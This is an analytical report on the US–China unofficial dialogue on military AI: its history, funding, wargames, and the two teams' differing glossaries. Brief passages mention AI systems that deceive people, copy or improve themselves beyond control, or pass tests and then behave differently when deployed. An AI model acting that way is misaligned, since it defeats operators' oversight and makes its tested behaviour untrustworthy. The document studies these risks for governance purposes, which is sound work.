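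Tension may have affected what the teams achieved more than how often they met. Xiao conceded that it had limited their results to some degree, and she and Zhu wrote that the discussions had progressed "haltingly". In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, Hass similarly described progress as "very jagged", saying that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing while others brought a sudden step forward.

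At the fifth round, in October 2021, some experts urged the group to turn its research into information for the public, according to CISS. The teams agreed the following April to publish their results "in due course", and in Milan in September 2023 they were still promising a report. CISS published its interim report in April 2024, two and a half years after the experts' request. The first glossary followed four months later.

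### From weapons to loss of control

At first the teams talked mainly about weapons. Before the third round they split into groups to study the limits on AI-enabled weapons that Allen later described. At the meeting they discussed three dangers the two countries might reduce together: errors caused by skewed data, the illegal spread of AI technology, and the abuse of AI-enabled weapons. They also wanted a mechanism for managing crises that involve AI.

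In the fifth round, the teams worked through five imaginary crises in which autonomous systems made a conflict worse. Besides what a weapon should be allowed to do, they now also had to consider how a clash could grow. There were few real cases to study. According to Xiao and Zhu, the scenarios the teams wrote over the years included lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, machines in space and the deep ocean, and AI models that advise commanders in battle.

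By the sixth round, the teams were interested in confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as giving notice of an exercise, that make a rival's conduct easier to understand and lower the risk of war by mistake. But they concluded that they would first need some agreement on rules for using lethal autonomous weapons. They also spent a session on how to test AI systems before armed forces use them, a subject that applies to far more than weapons.

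The agenda began to widen noticeably in 2023. One change, documented in CISS's reports, was the addition of international governance. On 10 September, at the sixth seminar of their own, the Chinese experts observed that the United Nations and the major powers were paying more attention to AI governance and suggested that the two teams work on it too. Nine days later the joint terminology group agreed to put international governance on the agenda for Milan (CISS 2023), and the teams discussed it there on 29 September. The order of events suggests that the idea came from the Chinese side, although the Americans may have been considering it too.

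Milan was also the first round at which CISS mentioned large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The teams discussed them in the same session as swarms of different kinds of drones and the use of AI in natural disasters. CISS said the teams looked for ways to avoid relying too heavily on algorithms.

Weapons were still on the agenda in Munich in February 2024, where the six terms the teams discussed included "weapons systems", "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". In Bali that June, the teams gave whole sessions to AI companies and the official talks, alongside glossary terms and a simulated crisis. They moved further from weapons in Venice in October. One session covered the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, including risks in armed conflict, and how to regulate such systems. Another covered how AI produces disinformation. According to CISS, the only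 other session was about the project's next steps.

The next round continued with the new subject. The two sides brought a total of 20 terms for AI risks to Munich and then exchanged definitions of nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In Dubai they worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into levels and on the definition of "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system. CISS reported that they also ran two exercises, one about threats from non-state actors and the other about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

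The fourteenth round took these subjects further. CISS said the teams discussed how AI affects biological security and how alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, might prevent a loss of control. They also compared the two countries' recent AI policies.

Some of these worries predated the sessions about them. The illegal spread of AI technology was on the list in 2020, and in its interim report of April 2024 CISS named hackers and terrorists among the people who might misuse AI. The teams later gave such threats more of their meeting time.

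Changes in the technology explain much of the shift. In 2019, most of the military systems that worried people were built for a single task, such as finding a target. General-purpose models that can help someone write malicious code or plan an attack raise different questions, which experts on AI and security had a responsibility to consider.

Politics probably helped too. Xiao and Zhu thought the two countries would find it easier to agree on the broad governance of AI than on military matters. They were discussing governments, but the same reasoning applies to experts, some of whom work for military universities. A terrorist with a biological weapon threatens both countries, while a rule about autonomous weapons would limit what each could do against the other. The newer agenda is therefore easier to agree on, but it does less to prevent the danger that first brought the teams together,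 a war between the two countries that neither wanted.

The teams have continued to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, both in Dubai, where they started from what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima, and in the latest Munich round. CISS also remains interested in ordinary military AI. The day before the twelfth round, its experts met Europeans in Munich to discuss AI in modern conflicts and confidence-building measures, according to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

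### Why the teams kept meeting

The dialogue started at a lucky time, because the teams were able to meet in Beijing and Munich before the pandemic stopped most travel. If it had started six months later, they would have had to discuss autonomous weapons online with people they had never met. Meserole said at the webinar that they had set aside time at these meetings for dinners and private conversations, and that the relationships formed there were a great advantage once everything moved online.

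Meeting online then kept the project going. It cost little, and nobody needed a visa or had to quarantine. Smaller groups could also work between rounds. The terminology group met by video twice in the seven weeks before Milan, so the teams were already back at work when they met in person. But the four online rounds relied on friendships that had begun in person, and they may not have helped much to create new ones.

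When the teams resumed meeting in person, they met in third countries, so neither side had to host the other at a bad moment or explain at home why it was receiving a rival's military experts. Visas may have been another reason, since a professor at a PLA university could expect difficulty getting one for the United States. Six of the nine rounds known to have met in person took place in Germany or Italy, both American allies, so Hass and Kahl's description of the venues as "neutral countries" is only partly accurate.

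Four of those nine were in Munich, each at about the time of the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of leaders, officials and security experts. The second round took place during the 2020 conference and the ninth on the last day of the 2024 one. China Policy's *Munich Security Report 2025 less criticism than before* gives the dates of the 2025 conference as 14 to 16 February, so the twelfth round ended on its opening day. Kahl had announced a month earlier that the teams would meet on the sidelines (Xu 2025, China Daily). The fourteenth round ended the day before the 2026 conference began. People already going to Munich needed to stay only a day or two longer, and the conference gave the teams a regular date.

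CISS has since also used the trip to meet European experts. From 2024 to 2025 it held four dialogues on AI with them, together with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). The fourth was in Munich on 12 February 2025, the day before the twelfth round with Brookings. The fifth was there on 10 February 2026, again the day before the meeting with the Americans. CISS (2026) said the fifth dialogue covered the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors, which was also on the agenda with the Americans, so the Chinese experts could prepare once for both.

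These arrangements make meetings cheaper and easier to plan, but they cannot explain how the dialogue continued through its hardest years. No round is known to have taken place in Munich between February 2020 and February 2024, and the talks with the Europeans began only in 2024.

Funding better explains the whole period. At the webinar Xiao appeared to credit Minderoo with supporting the first round, although the automated transcript garbles the name. CISS named Minderoo as a co-host in Milan and as a supporter in Bali, where the teams met in June 2024. It described Minderoo as Australian, which may itself be an advantage. In January 2025 Kahl said that the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo. CISS did not mention Berggruen in its reports from Milan and Bali, although Hass and Kahl still credited it in April 2024.

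A private foundation in a third country can keep paying when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad, while a government ministry might stop. A ministry's money would also make the talks look more official. But the dialogue depends heavily on one donor, and neither host has said how it would continue if Forrest lost interest.

Kahl also credited "consistent teams". There was more continuity just below the leaders than among them. Allen had left and Fu had stopped appearing in CISS's reports, but Xiao had been there since 2019 and Hass was still involved in 2026. Meserole kept coming after he changed jobs, and Edelman spoke in 2026 of seven years' experience. People who had sat through the early arguments were still there to tell newcomers why the teams had settled on a particular word.

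Xiao gave three reasons of her own at the webinar:

- Both teams thought the subject extremely important, above all where AI had military uses, and the technology was developing quickly.
- Both believed that the two countries could not afford a misunderstanding about it. Their governments might not be ready for direct talks, so scholars should do the research in advance.
- They had an encouraging precedent. The five nuclear powers that are permanent members of the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussion.

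She added that it mattered a great deal for the two teams to want the same things from the dialogue. Her first two reasons explain why people wanted to continue, but many people in both countries wanted better communication in these years and did not get it. The third can apply only from 2022, more than two years into the dialogue, and explains the glossary better than the dialogue itself. Dong thought that work on definitions had helped the teams through the difficult period because they could learn from a disagreement without resolving it.

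Xiao did not mention the two governments' attitudes, though they must have mattered. The Chinese team included people from military universities and state think tanks, and Beijing could have stopped them from attending at any time. Xiao and Zhu wrote that both hosts reported their progress to government departments. Officials who knew about the meetings and let them continue presumably saw some use in them, or at least little harm.

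Edelman's explanation that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust also applies to the governments. In the podcast he compared the talks to those of the Cold War, when the Americans and the Soviets sometimes managed to discuss matters that threatened them both. Americans have said for years that the technology is moving too fast for their government to keep up, and he thought it significant that people in Beijing now say the same about theirs.

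Shared interest is probably necessary, but the official talks on AI suggest that it is not enough. Both governments had an interest in avoiding an accidental war, yet after their first official AI meeting in May 2024 they did not hold another for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter AI Safety in China. The unofficial teams met five times in that period. They had a donor, a regular date in Munich, and experienced members who did not have to answer in public for what they said.

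Other unofficial U.S.-China talks have also lasted. Those on the digital economy held their eighth meeting in late October 2025, while the tariff dispute was still unsettled, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They met in Beijing, so talks on some subjects evidently do not need to be held in a third country. Military AI is more sensitive than digital trade, but the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have continued partly because unofficial talks cost little and commit nobody, which gives both governments little reason to end them.

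## How the meetings work

The two teams prepare in writing for each round, spend a day or two in moderated sessions and exercises, and then continue in smaller groups until the next round. They do nearly all of this in private.

### The privacy rule

At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, Chris Meserole said the teams had explicitly decided at the start not to be very public. He thought this took pressure off the participants, who could try out an argument, or drop one, without having to defend it in the press.

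The essays by Fu and Allen came out about fourteen months after the first round, though Meserole remembered a few years going by before the teams published anything. He may have been thinking of the glossary, which took almost five years. The day after the essays appeared, Li Bin, who then led the Chinese team, presented its findings at a Tsinghua forum, with Meserole on the panel, according to CISS (2020).

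The talks were never secret. One day after the second round, *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) listed the subjects and named all seven members of the Chinese team. But outsiders could not learn who had argued for what, and mostly still cannot. CISS's reports usually describe what "experts" agreed or believed, and seldom say which expert said it.

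The privacy rule also allows the two governments some access. The hosts reported to government departments and invited official observers, according to Xiao and Zhu, who did not say how often observers came or whether both governments sent them. Officials benefit from hearing an argument in person instead of relying on a summary, but a professor at a military university will probably speak more carefully with an official in the room.

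Some participants in such talks assume that the other government is listening. A former senior American official who took part in a separate US–China series, which met in Thailand in 2024, told DefenseScoop that every meeting surely included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their views to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would carry them there quickly.

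### The memos on how AI fails

Meserole said that before the first few rounds, each side sent the other memos on how it understood particular topics. CISS's reports from 2020 fit this account. According to Huang, the two sides exchanged the results of their first phase of research before they met in Munich, and CISS described a similar exchange before the third round. Neither report mentions a memo on AI failures. The teams have not published any of the memos, so only Meserole's description is available.

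He thought the most valuable ones dealt with failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. In an example from Fu's 2020 essay, another country contaminates the data a system learns from, the system then produces false reconnaissance, and commanders move their forces because of it.

In 2020 the Chinese team included people who could write about such things in technical detail. Two of the seven members Huang named, Bai Qianqian and Hao Yinghao, were senior engineers at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company that makes military electronics. Neither worked for a firm that builds general-purpose AI models. A third member, Liu Wei, ran a university laboratory on how people work with computers.

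Meserole rated these memos so highly because a country that thinks its rival is careless has a motive to cut corners on safety, and the memos weaken that motive. The table below illustrates the motive with invented numbers. Each country either keeps full safeguards on its military AI or cuts corners to field it sooner. The first number in each cell is the result's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

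| Illustration only | China keeps safeguards | China cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps safeguards** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US cuts corners** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best when both are careful, but a country that is careful alone does worst, because it falls behind and still faces its rival's unreliable weapons. The United States should therefore keep its safeguards if it expects China to do so, and otherwise cut corners. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game.

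Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China keeping its safeguards. For the United States, keeping its own safeguards is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and dropping them is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping them is the better choice only when *p* is above one half.

Suppose American planners see a 40 per cent chance that the Chinese understand how these systems fail, and an 80 per cent chance that the Chinese would be careful if they did. Suppose also that a country that doesn't understand the failures is never careful. Then *p* is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the Americans cut corners. If a good memo raises the first estimate to 90 per cent, *p* rises to 0.72 and the Americans keep their safeguards, even though the Chinese weapons haven't changed. Since both teams write memos, the same can happen in Beijing.

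Meserole believed that something like this did happen. He said participants could use the memos to answer people who wanted to rush military AI into service on the grounds that the other side did not understand the technology. He did not name any of these people or any programme that slowed down, so his account shows that the memos gave participants a useful argument, but not that it changed a decision.

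The memos also don't change the second estimate, the chance that China would act on what its experts know. If American planners put that chance at only 50 per cent, *p* after the memo is just 0.45, and cutting corners still looks better. The experts who wrote the memos do not approve weapons, so a Chinese engineer can describe a flaw perfectly while a PLA unit skips the test for it to meet a deadline, and the same could happen at the Pentagon.

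The result also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a country would gain so much from being the only one to cut corners that the 3s in the table should be 5s. Cutting corners is then worth 2 + 3*p*, one point more than being careful, whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance can't solve. The two countries would need an agreement that each could check.

It is unclear which table is closer to the truth. Armed forces have their own reasons to avoid weapons that fail, which supports the first. But a commander who thinks a few months' lead could decide a war may accept many failures to get it.

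The risk of disclosure that Guest and Williams warned about also limits what experts can put in a memo. The best proof of care would be a record of how a particular weapon failed its tests and what its makers then changed, but armed forces keep such records secret. The teams would have had to write about failures more generally, and by 2019 any competent group of researchers could have learned a good deal about those from published work. Such a memo is therefore decent evidence that its authors understand the problem, but weak evidence about anyone's weapons.

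Colin Kahl later returned to the idea in his response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He suggested that the two countries develop a shared classification of failures and incidents, and exchange their principles for testing military AI and their documentation, though not their code. The early memos presumably never led to a joint list of this kind, since he was still proposing one. Kahl acknowledged that verification is hard, because an outsider can hardly tell a drone that carries AI software from one that does not, and the openness needed to prove the difference could expose weaknesses to a rival.

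Writing things down also helps the two sides understand each other. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in the Thailand series, told DefenseScoop that the two sides there had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both put their views in print. Even ordinary words caused trouble, because where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform".

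### Sessions, side conversations and work between rounds

The first three rounds each lasted about a day, according to Fu and Allen, while most of the recent ones have lasted two. The leaders usually make opening remarks, the teams work through several sessions on set topics, and someone from each side closes the meeting.

The two sides share the job of chairing sessions. According to CISS, Ryan Hass moderated the session on definitions in October 2021, and Zhu Qichao moderated the one on imaginary crises. CISS also reported that Dong Ting and Jackie Kerr, one from each team, ran the session on terms together in Bali. The teams also set aside time to plan. They spent a whole session in Bali on the project's future and, according to CISS, another in Venice.

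The dinners and private talks that Meserole valued may also help participants understand what they heard in the sessions. A side conversation may be the only place where someone who works for the state can say that a colleague's official-sounding answer was incomplete. Outsiders can't check whether this happens, because nobody takes minutes at the dinners.

Between rounds, each host organises research by its own experts, as CISS explained before the fifth round. The two teams also have joint working groups, including one on terminology. In September 2023, they decided in Milan to develop scenarios together, and CISS said in its April 2024 interim report that they had agreed to set up a working group for this. The group would simulate typical military uses of AI, work out rules for AI weapons and look for ways to control a crisis.

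The scenarios group was also supposed to write principles for designing a good scenario and collect its work in a publication. That publication does not seem to have appeared, which is a pity, because other governments could have used it in their own exercises.

### Scenarios and games

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios. She told the Brookings webinar that the first ones were very simple. The teams read a short description of an imaginary event and discussed it. She wanted people to go beyond their prepared statements, and an expert who has one on autonomous weapons is less likely to have one on a specific incident, such as a drone hitting the wrong ship.

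She recalled that even the first attempt included AI and the use of nuclear weapons. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that, and it was. Because the events were imaginary, people could discuss things that might have been too alarming to raise directly.

The earliest scenarios in CISS's reports are the five escalation cases of October 2021. In the next round, the teams used similar cases to think about rules for lethal autonomous weapons. CISS reported that everyone accepted that force must comply with international law, and that the hard questions were how each side interprets compliance and who is responsible for mistakes. Concrete cases help expose this kind of disagreement, because people who endorse the same principle can still disagree about whether a particular strike broke it.

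Both of those rounds were online. Once the two sides were meeting in person again, they could play proper games, in which Schneider put Americans and Chinese on the same team. In one kind she described, an AI-enabled mistake during a conventional war threatens to cause unintended escalation. In Bali she ran a simulation of several crises involving AI. The experts split into groups to work out what could go wrong and how to stop the conflict from escalating. CISS did not say whether the groups were mixed, but Schneider's account seven months later suggests that they were.

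Each team includes both Americans and Chinese, so players aren't competing for their countries. An American has to agree on a decision with a Chinese colleague and hears the reasons for and against it. In an ordinary wargame, the American would have to guess what China will do next.

Schneider also wrote the accidents in her scenarios so that no one, including her, could tell which country had caused them. If a scenario said that a Chinese drone had sunk an American ship, the Chinese experts would feel obliged to defend it, especially those employed by the government. When either country could be at fault, each side has to look for a rule it could accept whether it had caused the accident or suffered it. Immediate retaliation, for example, seems less attractive to players whose own drone may have malfunctioned.

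But if the players know that the event was an accident, the game leaves out whether it was deliberate, the question governments would argue about most in a real crisis. Xiao warned in the 2026 collection written with colleagues that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts, because autonomous and opaque systems make it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack. Schneider did not say whether her players always know the cause.

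The Thailand series addressed that question directly. In one role-play, between countries with names like Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon kills the other's pilot because of an error in its algorithm. According to the former official who spoke to DefenseScoop, the participants soon realised that nobody would believe this explanation unless the country had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The group went on to draft standards for investigating accidents, since neither country was likely to let the other lead the inquiry.

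### What the choice of scenarios reveals

The two sides have taken turns proposing scenarios, which Schneider found valuable in itself. Writing a scenario makes a team decide what it is worried about, and the other team then learns what those worries are. She said the differences between the American and Chinese proposals were revealing but gave no example, and CISS has not said which side proposed which scenarios.

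At least some of the subjects are known. CISS reported that those discussed in Milan included drone swarms, language models and natural disasters. Drone swarms are difficult because one person cannot supervise every machine in them. A language model may give a commander such fluent advice that the staff stop checking it. Natural disasters may have been easier to discuss because they involve no enemy.

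CISS reported two exercises from Dubai, neither of which had to treat either country as the adversary. One gave the countries a common enemy in non-state actors. The other dealt with inconsistent AI systems, which may pass a test and then act differently in a situation that looks the same to their operators.

CISS did not describe the plots. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay from the dialogue, the American participant Kyle Chan describes a case that would make a good plot, in which a group attacks one country and makes the attack seem to come from another. He proposed an emergency line between Washington and Beijing so that the two could establish who was responsible before either retaliated.

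A list of scenarios is still an imperfect guide to what a country fears. A team might propose a subject because it is safe to talk about, or because it puts the other side in an awkward position. It might also avoid the subject that worries it most, to keep a rival from learning about it. The choices most reliably show what each team is willing to discuss.

Lu Chuanying, who played in several of the exercises, was most impressed by the discussions among people with very different backgrounds, which gave him a better idea of how a conflict involving AI might develop. He said that AI can bring commanders better information very quickly, but that it also creates uncertainties that can lead to escalation. He noticed that nobody wanted events to get out of control, and that almost everyone kept insisting on human control. He concluded that countries should hold back in developing and using military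 AI, and that the world urgently needs rules for it.

These lessons are sensible, but Lu could have believed them all before he played. They are also close to the Chinese government's public position. None of the speakers at the webinar described a player who changed his mind, which would be better evidence that the games teach people something.

### Whether a game can predict a crisis

Schneider said the aim was to understand the most dangerous futures and find ways to avoid them, not to forecast what will happen.

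Her caution is reasonable. The players are mostly academics and former officials, while in a real crisis other people would make the decisions, with lives at stake and under pressure from an angry public. The players have also met for years and want to prevent a war, so their imaginary crises may well end more calmly than a real one would. Hiding the countries' names leaves out Taiwan, alliances and decades of mutual suspicion, which would all affect how leaders interpret an accident. The teams have also played only a few games, so even if one ended in escalation, nobody could say whether the same players would escalate again.

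No one has been able to test a game's forecast of a military crisis between the United States and China caused by AI, because no such crisis is known to have happened. Sun Chenghao, in his response to Melanie Sisson, wrote that there is too little data on real failures of military AI to calculate how probable a crisis is. He considered simulations more practical but incomplete, because nobody can foresee every plausible future. Sisson made a similar point about ranking dangers by counting the scenarios in which they appear.

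A game can still provide useful, if more limited, evidence. If it ends in a war that none of the players wanted, they have found at least one route to such a war and can look for a way to block it. They learn much less from a calm ending, which may only mean that they were sensible and had plenty of time. The questions players ask can also be worth recording. If every group wants to know whether a person approved the strike, the two countries could arrange in advance to tell each other.

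### After a round

CISS normally publishes a short report within a few weeks of a round, and sometimes within a day. It does not always mention the exercises, and mentioned none in its account of the Venice round or in its February 2026 report from Munich on the fourteenth round.

Members of the two teams have also begun to publish essays together. Chan's essay built on remarks Kahl made at a recent round, and an American and two Chinese participants replied to it. One of them, Qi Haotian, broadly agreed with Chan and suggested more joint discussions of scenarios in unofficial talks as a modest early step. The exchange resembles the early memos, in which one expert set out a view in writing for the other side to examine, but the essays are public and signed.

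Participants also appear together in public. Hass said in the Brookings podcast that Xiao and R. David Edelman described the dialogue onstage at a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026. The games remain private, and neither host appears to have published an account of how one ended, including whether a mixed team has ever let a simulated accident escalate into war.

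## The two glossaries of AI terms

Each team has published its own definitions of terms in military AI and AI risk. The two lists have almost identical headings, but the definitions differ because neither team edited the other's. At the January 2025 webinar, Andrew Forrest praised the publication of "a common glossary", and Colin Kahl spoke of the two teams building "a glossary" (Brookings). Both descriptions are misleading, because the teams have not agreed on a shared text.

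Under the heading "intelligent cluster/swarm systems", the US team defines groups of robots or uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions. The Chinese team begins with a national technical standard, which defines an AI cluster as a set of computing units, such as servers, under unified control. It then defines swarm intelligence, which is closer to what the US team meant. Without comparing definitions, two negotiators could discuss limits on "intelligent clusters" for some time before realising that one meant drones and the other a data centre.

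### From one planned glossary to two

The teams originally meant to write a single glossary. Their working group on terminology first met in August 2023. The experts discussed a framework and a list of entries, and each side agreed to explain its own entries before they talked again (CISS). At the second meeting, a month later, they went through 25 entries that appeared on both sides' lists and agreed to settle the principles of a "joint glossary" and then publish it (CISS).

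By the interim report of April 2024, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, for a total of 81 different terms. The 25 terms on both lists made up about 60% of the American list and 40% of the Chinese one. CISS wrote that these 25 had achieved "joint interpretation". This more likely means that both sides had chosen to define them than that they had agreed on definitions, because the lists already had 25 terms in common the previous September, when the experts had barely begun to discuss meanings.

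The working method has stayed much the same. Each side proposes terms, the two sides agree on which ones to define, each writes its own definitions, and they compare them. The lists they published in August 2024 each had 26 entries, in the same order and under the same five headings.

Neither host has explained why one glossary became two, but the choice of sources was probably a major reason. The teams had decided to work from official and authoritative documents. The scholars could not change the wording of such documents, whether a Pentagon directive or a paper that Beijing had submitted to the United Nations. A merged definition would have had to favour one government's wording or use wording that neither had adopted. With parallel lists, each team could report its own country's usage accurately. Ryan Hass said at the webinar that the dialogue was not an exercise in finding "the lowest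 common denominator".

Xiao Qian was still talking about a joint glossary at that webinar, more than four months after the separate lists came out. She had been encouraged by the nuclear glossary, a single text agreed by five governments. If they could reach consensus on such sensitive terms, she asked, why couldn't China and the United States do the same for AI? The five governments had already issued a first edition in 2015, with China leading the work, so the precedent is older than her account suggests. She said the nuclear text took ten years. The AI teams published their first lists just over a year after the working group's first meeting, but they didn't have to agree on a single text, which is the hardest part.

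| Publication | US team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| First lists | 30 August 2024: 26 entries on weapons, autonomy, command and human control | 30 August 2024: 26 entries under the same headings |
| Risk terms | 15 March 2025: nine terms | 22 March 2025: the same nine terms |
| Loss of control | 20 January 2026: one definition | 20 January 2026: a paper on the one term |

CISS reported nine risk terms from the Munich round of February 2025. On the American side, they are catastrophic risk, existential risk, controllability, governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, strategic stability, dual-use technology and "out of control AI-powered military crisis". They do not include artificial general intelligence, on which the teams differ.

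CISS published the second part of the Chinese risk glossary, which deals only with loss of control, on the same day as the last American addition. That part and the American addition therefore match term for term. Brookings keeps all its definitions on one page, which it calls a "living document" (Brookings Institution, 2024), while CISS issues separate reports. That is why Xiao and her colleagues could write in June 2026 that each side had published three.

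### Autonomous weapons

The US team follows the Pentagon's directive of January 2023, which defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that an operator is watching and can override. The definition does not address whether such weapons are acceptable. Under another heading, the team cites the directive's requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

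The Chinese entry has no comparable test. It consists mainly of passages from a working paper that China submitted in August 2022 to UN talks on these weapons. In that paper, China argued that general bans could damage countries' legitimate defence, and that a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if its autonomy plays no part in killing. China wanted states to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

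An unacceptable weapon, as CISS sets out the Chinese position, has at least these five features:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, place or target.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people predicted.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must remain under human control, be able to follow the law of war, and allow people to intervene at any time. The Chinese-language version from Xiao's working group is a little stricter because it requires that people be able to halt the weapon at any time, whereas intervening could mean only redirecting it.

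The unacceptable class is very narrow. A weapon can have or lack each of the five features, which gives 32 combinations, and only one is unacceptable. The combinations are not equally likely, but a designer could take almost any weapon out of the class by adding an off switch. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal, so the ban would prohibit very little that the law of war allows.

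The two classes also leave out some weapons, such as an anti-ship missile that chooses its own target from a stored list of warship types, never learns anything new and cannot be recalled. It isn't unacceptable, because it distinguishes between targets and does not evolve, but nobody can stop it after launch, so it isn't acceptable either. Under the American definition, it is an autonomous weapon.

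Suppose that, during a stand-off at sea, the United States and China promise to keep autonomous weapons out of the area. Under the Pentagon's definition, the promise would cover shipboard guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. If Beijing understood it to cover only the unacceptable class of autonomous weapons, Chinese ships could keep similar guns switched on. The Americans would then think China had broken the promise, while the Chinese would believe they had kept it.

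### Human control

Neither team found an official definition of "meaningful human control". The Americans used a three-part definition that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote in 2015 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that its use is lawful; and that the weapon is designed and tested, and the operators are trained, so that they can control it effectively.

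The Chinese team points out that the phrase comes from scholars and is not an official military term. The team takes it to mean that people confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target, when it locks on and before it strikes. The Chinese-language version again differs from the English, specifying that a person gives the *final* confirmation at these points and translating "meaningful" with a phrase closer to "purposeful".

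The main difference between the two teams is when a person has to decide. A commander might send 40 drones to destroy any air-defence radar they find in a certain area within an hour. If the commander understands the drones and the area well, and the drones have passed their tests, this could satisfy all three American conditions even if nobody monitors the drones after launch. It would not meet the Chinese standard unless someone confirmed the individual strikes. If the other side jammed the radio link, drones built to the Chinese standard would have to hold their fire, while those built to the American one could continue the attack.

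Suppose one of the American drones mistakes a hospital generator for a radar and hits it. To reassure Beijing, Washington says that the drones were under meaningful human control throughout. A Chinese official who applies his own team's definition would conclude that an American had looked at the target and approved the strike, so the accident would seem deliberate.

A weapon that waits for a person to approve each target is hardly autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. If all the weapons China calls "acceptable" needed this approval, many of them would not count as autonomous under the American definition. But the Chinese list's entry on "operation authorization" is looser. It describes giving an AI system permission to make decisions and act within a defined scope, under human supervision, which is much closer to the example of the commander with 40 drones.

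The Chinese team also has a broader term, "controllability", which it treats as another name for human control. It means that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate an AI system, and that a human bears final responsibility. A footnote in the Chinese version attributes this definition to Foreign Ministry position papers of 2021 and 2022, among other sources. The English translation omits the footnote, so people who read only English cannot see that the definition follows government policy. The US team divides this concept between two terms. "Controllability" is the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output, while "governability", taken from the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, includes the ability to switch the system off.

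### Loss of control

The US team defines loss of control as a context in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. It lists possible causes, including the system's misalignment and its ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. The definition cites no official source.

Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese paper, could not find an established definition in Chinese either. He built one from dictionaries, a work on command and control, and China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which describes a future AI that becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. Li's definition applies when either the system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene (CISS).

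The first alternative makes the Chinese term much broader. If a targeting program mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol vessel, it has not done what people intended, so Li's wording would cover the error even if the operator could shut the program down immediately, while the American wording would not. Li also includes cases in which terrorists use an AI system to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The system may do exactly what its user asks, and an American expert would probably call this misuse.

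If the two governments agreed to notify each other of any loss of control in a military AI system, Beijing, using Li's definition, might report ordinary malfunctions. American officers could take the first such report to mean that its operators could no longer control a Chinese weapon. Washington would send far fewer reports, and Beijing might suspect it of hiding accidents. A notice would be safer if it described what had happened and whether anyone could still stop it, instead of relying on the term "loss of control".

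Li borrows two further tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means the state supports the group and helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. He suggests both tests could apply by analogy, with an AI system in place of the group.

The analogy is useful for thinking about degrees of control, but it could complicate an argument over blame. Under the stricter test, a government might say that it never ordered the strike its weapon selected, and so did not control it. The other government could reply, with good reason, that a weapon in the hands of a state's own armed forces is not a separate group. Li does not claim that his analogy excuses anyone.

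### Strategic stability and escalation

The US team defines strategic stability as a temporary condition in which neither side has "a rational incentive" to start using military force against the other. The team gives no official source for this definition, which is wider than the classic Cold War one. That was mainly about whether either side could gain by launching its nuclear weapons first.

Chinese scholarship outside the glossary is only a rough guide to what the Chinese team means by the term, but it shows how broad the meaning can be. Many Chinese scholars also start from nuclear deterrence. Others include trade, political trust and crisis management in the stability of US–China relations. Jiang (2026) writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that Chinese strategists also worry that new technologies are linking areas such as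 space, cyberspace and AI, so that problems in one create risks in another. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 was the first to give these areas their own chapter.

In a crisis, a Chinese diplomat who held the broader view might warn that new American chip controls were undermining strategic stability. He could mean that they were damaging the whole relationship. An American using the US definition could take this to mean that China now saw a reason to use force.

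Another weakness of the American definition is that it doesn't make clear whether to judge the incentive to fire first by the facts or by what an operator believes. Two states can both have every reason to avoid a war and still start one after a false alarm from an AI system. A radar operator who believes that missiles are on the way may think it rational to fire first, although neither government had any incentive to do so a minute earlier.

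The entries on escalation deal with mistakes better. The US team adapted them from a 2024 RAND guide for military planners. They define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a threshold, or provokes a response that crosses one. At least one participant must consider the threshold significant. Escalation is unintentional if the state whose actions caused it did not mean to cross the threshold or did not foresee that it would.

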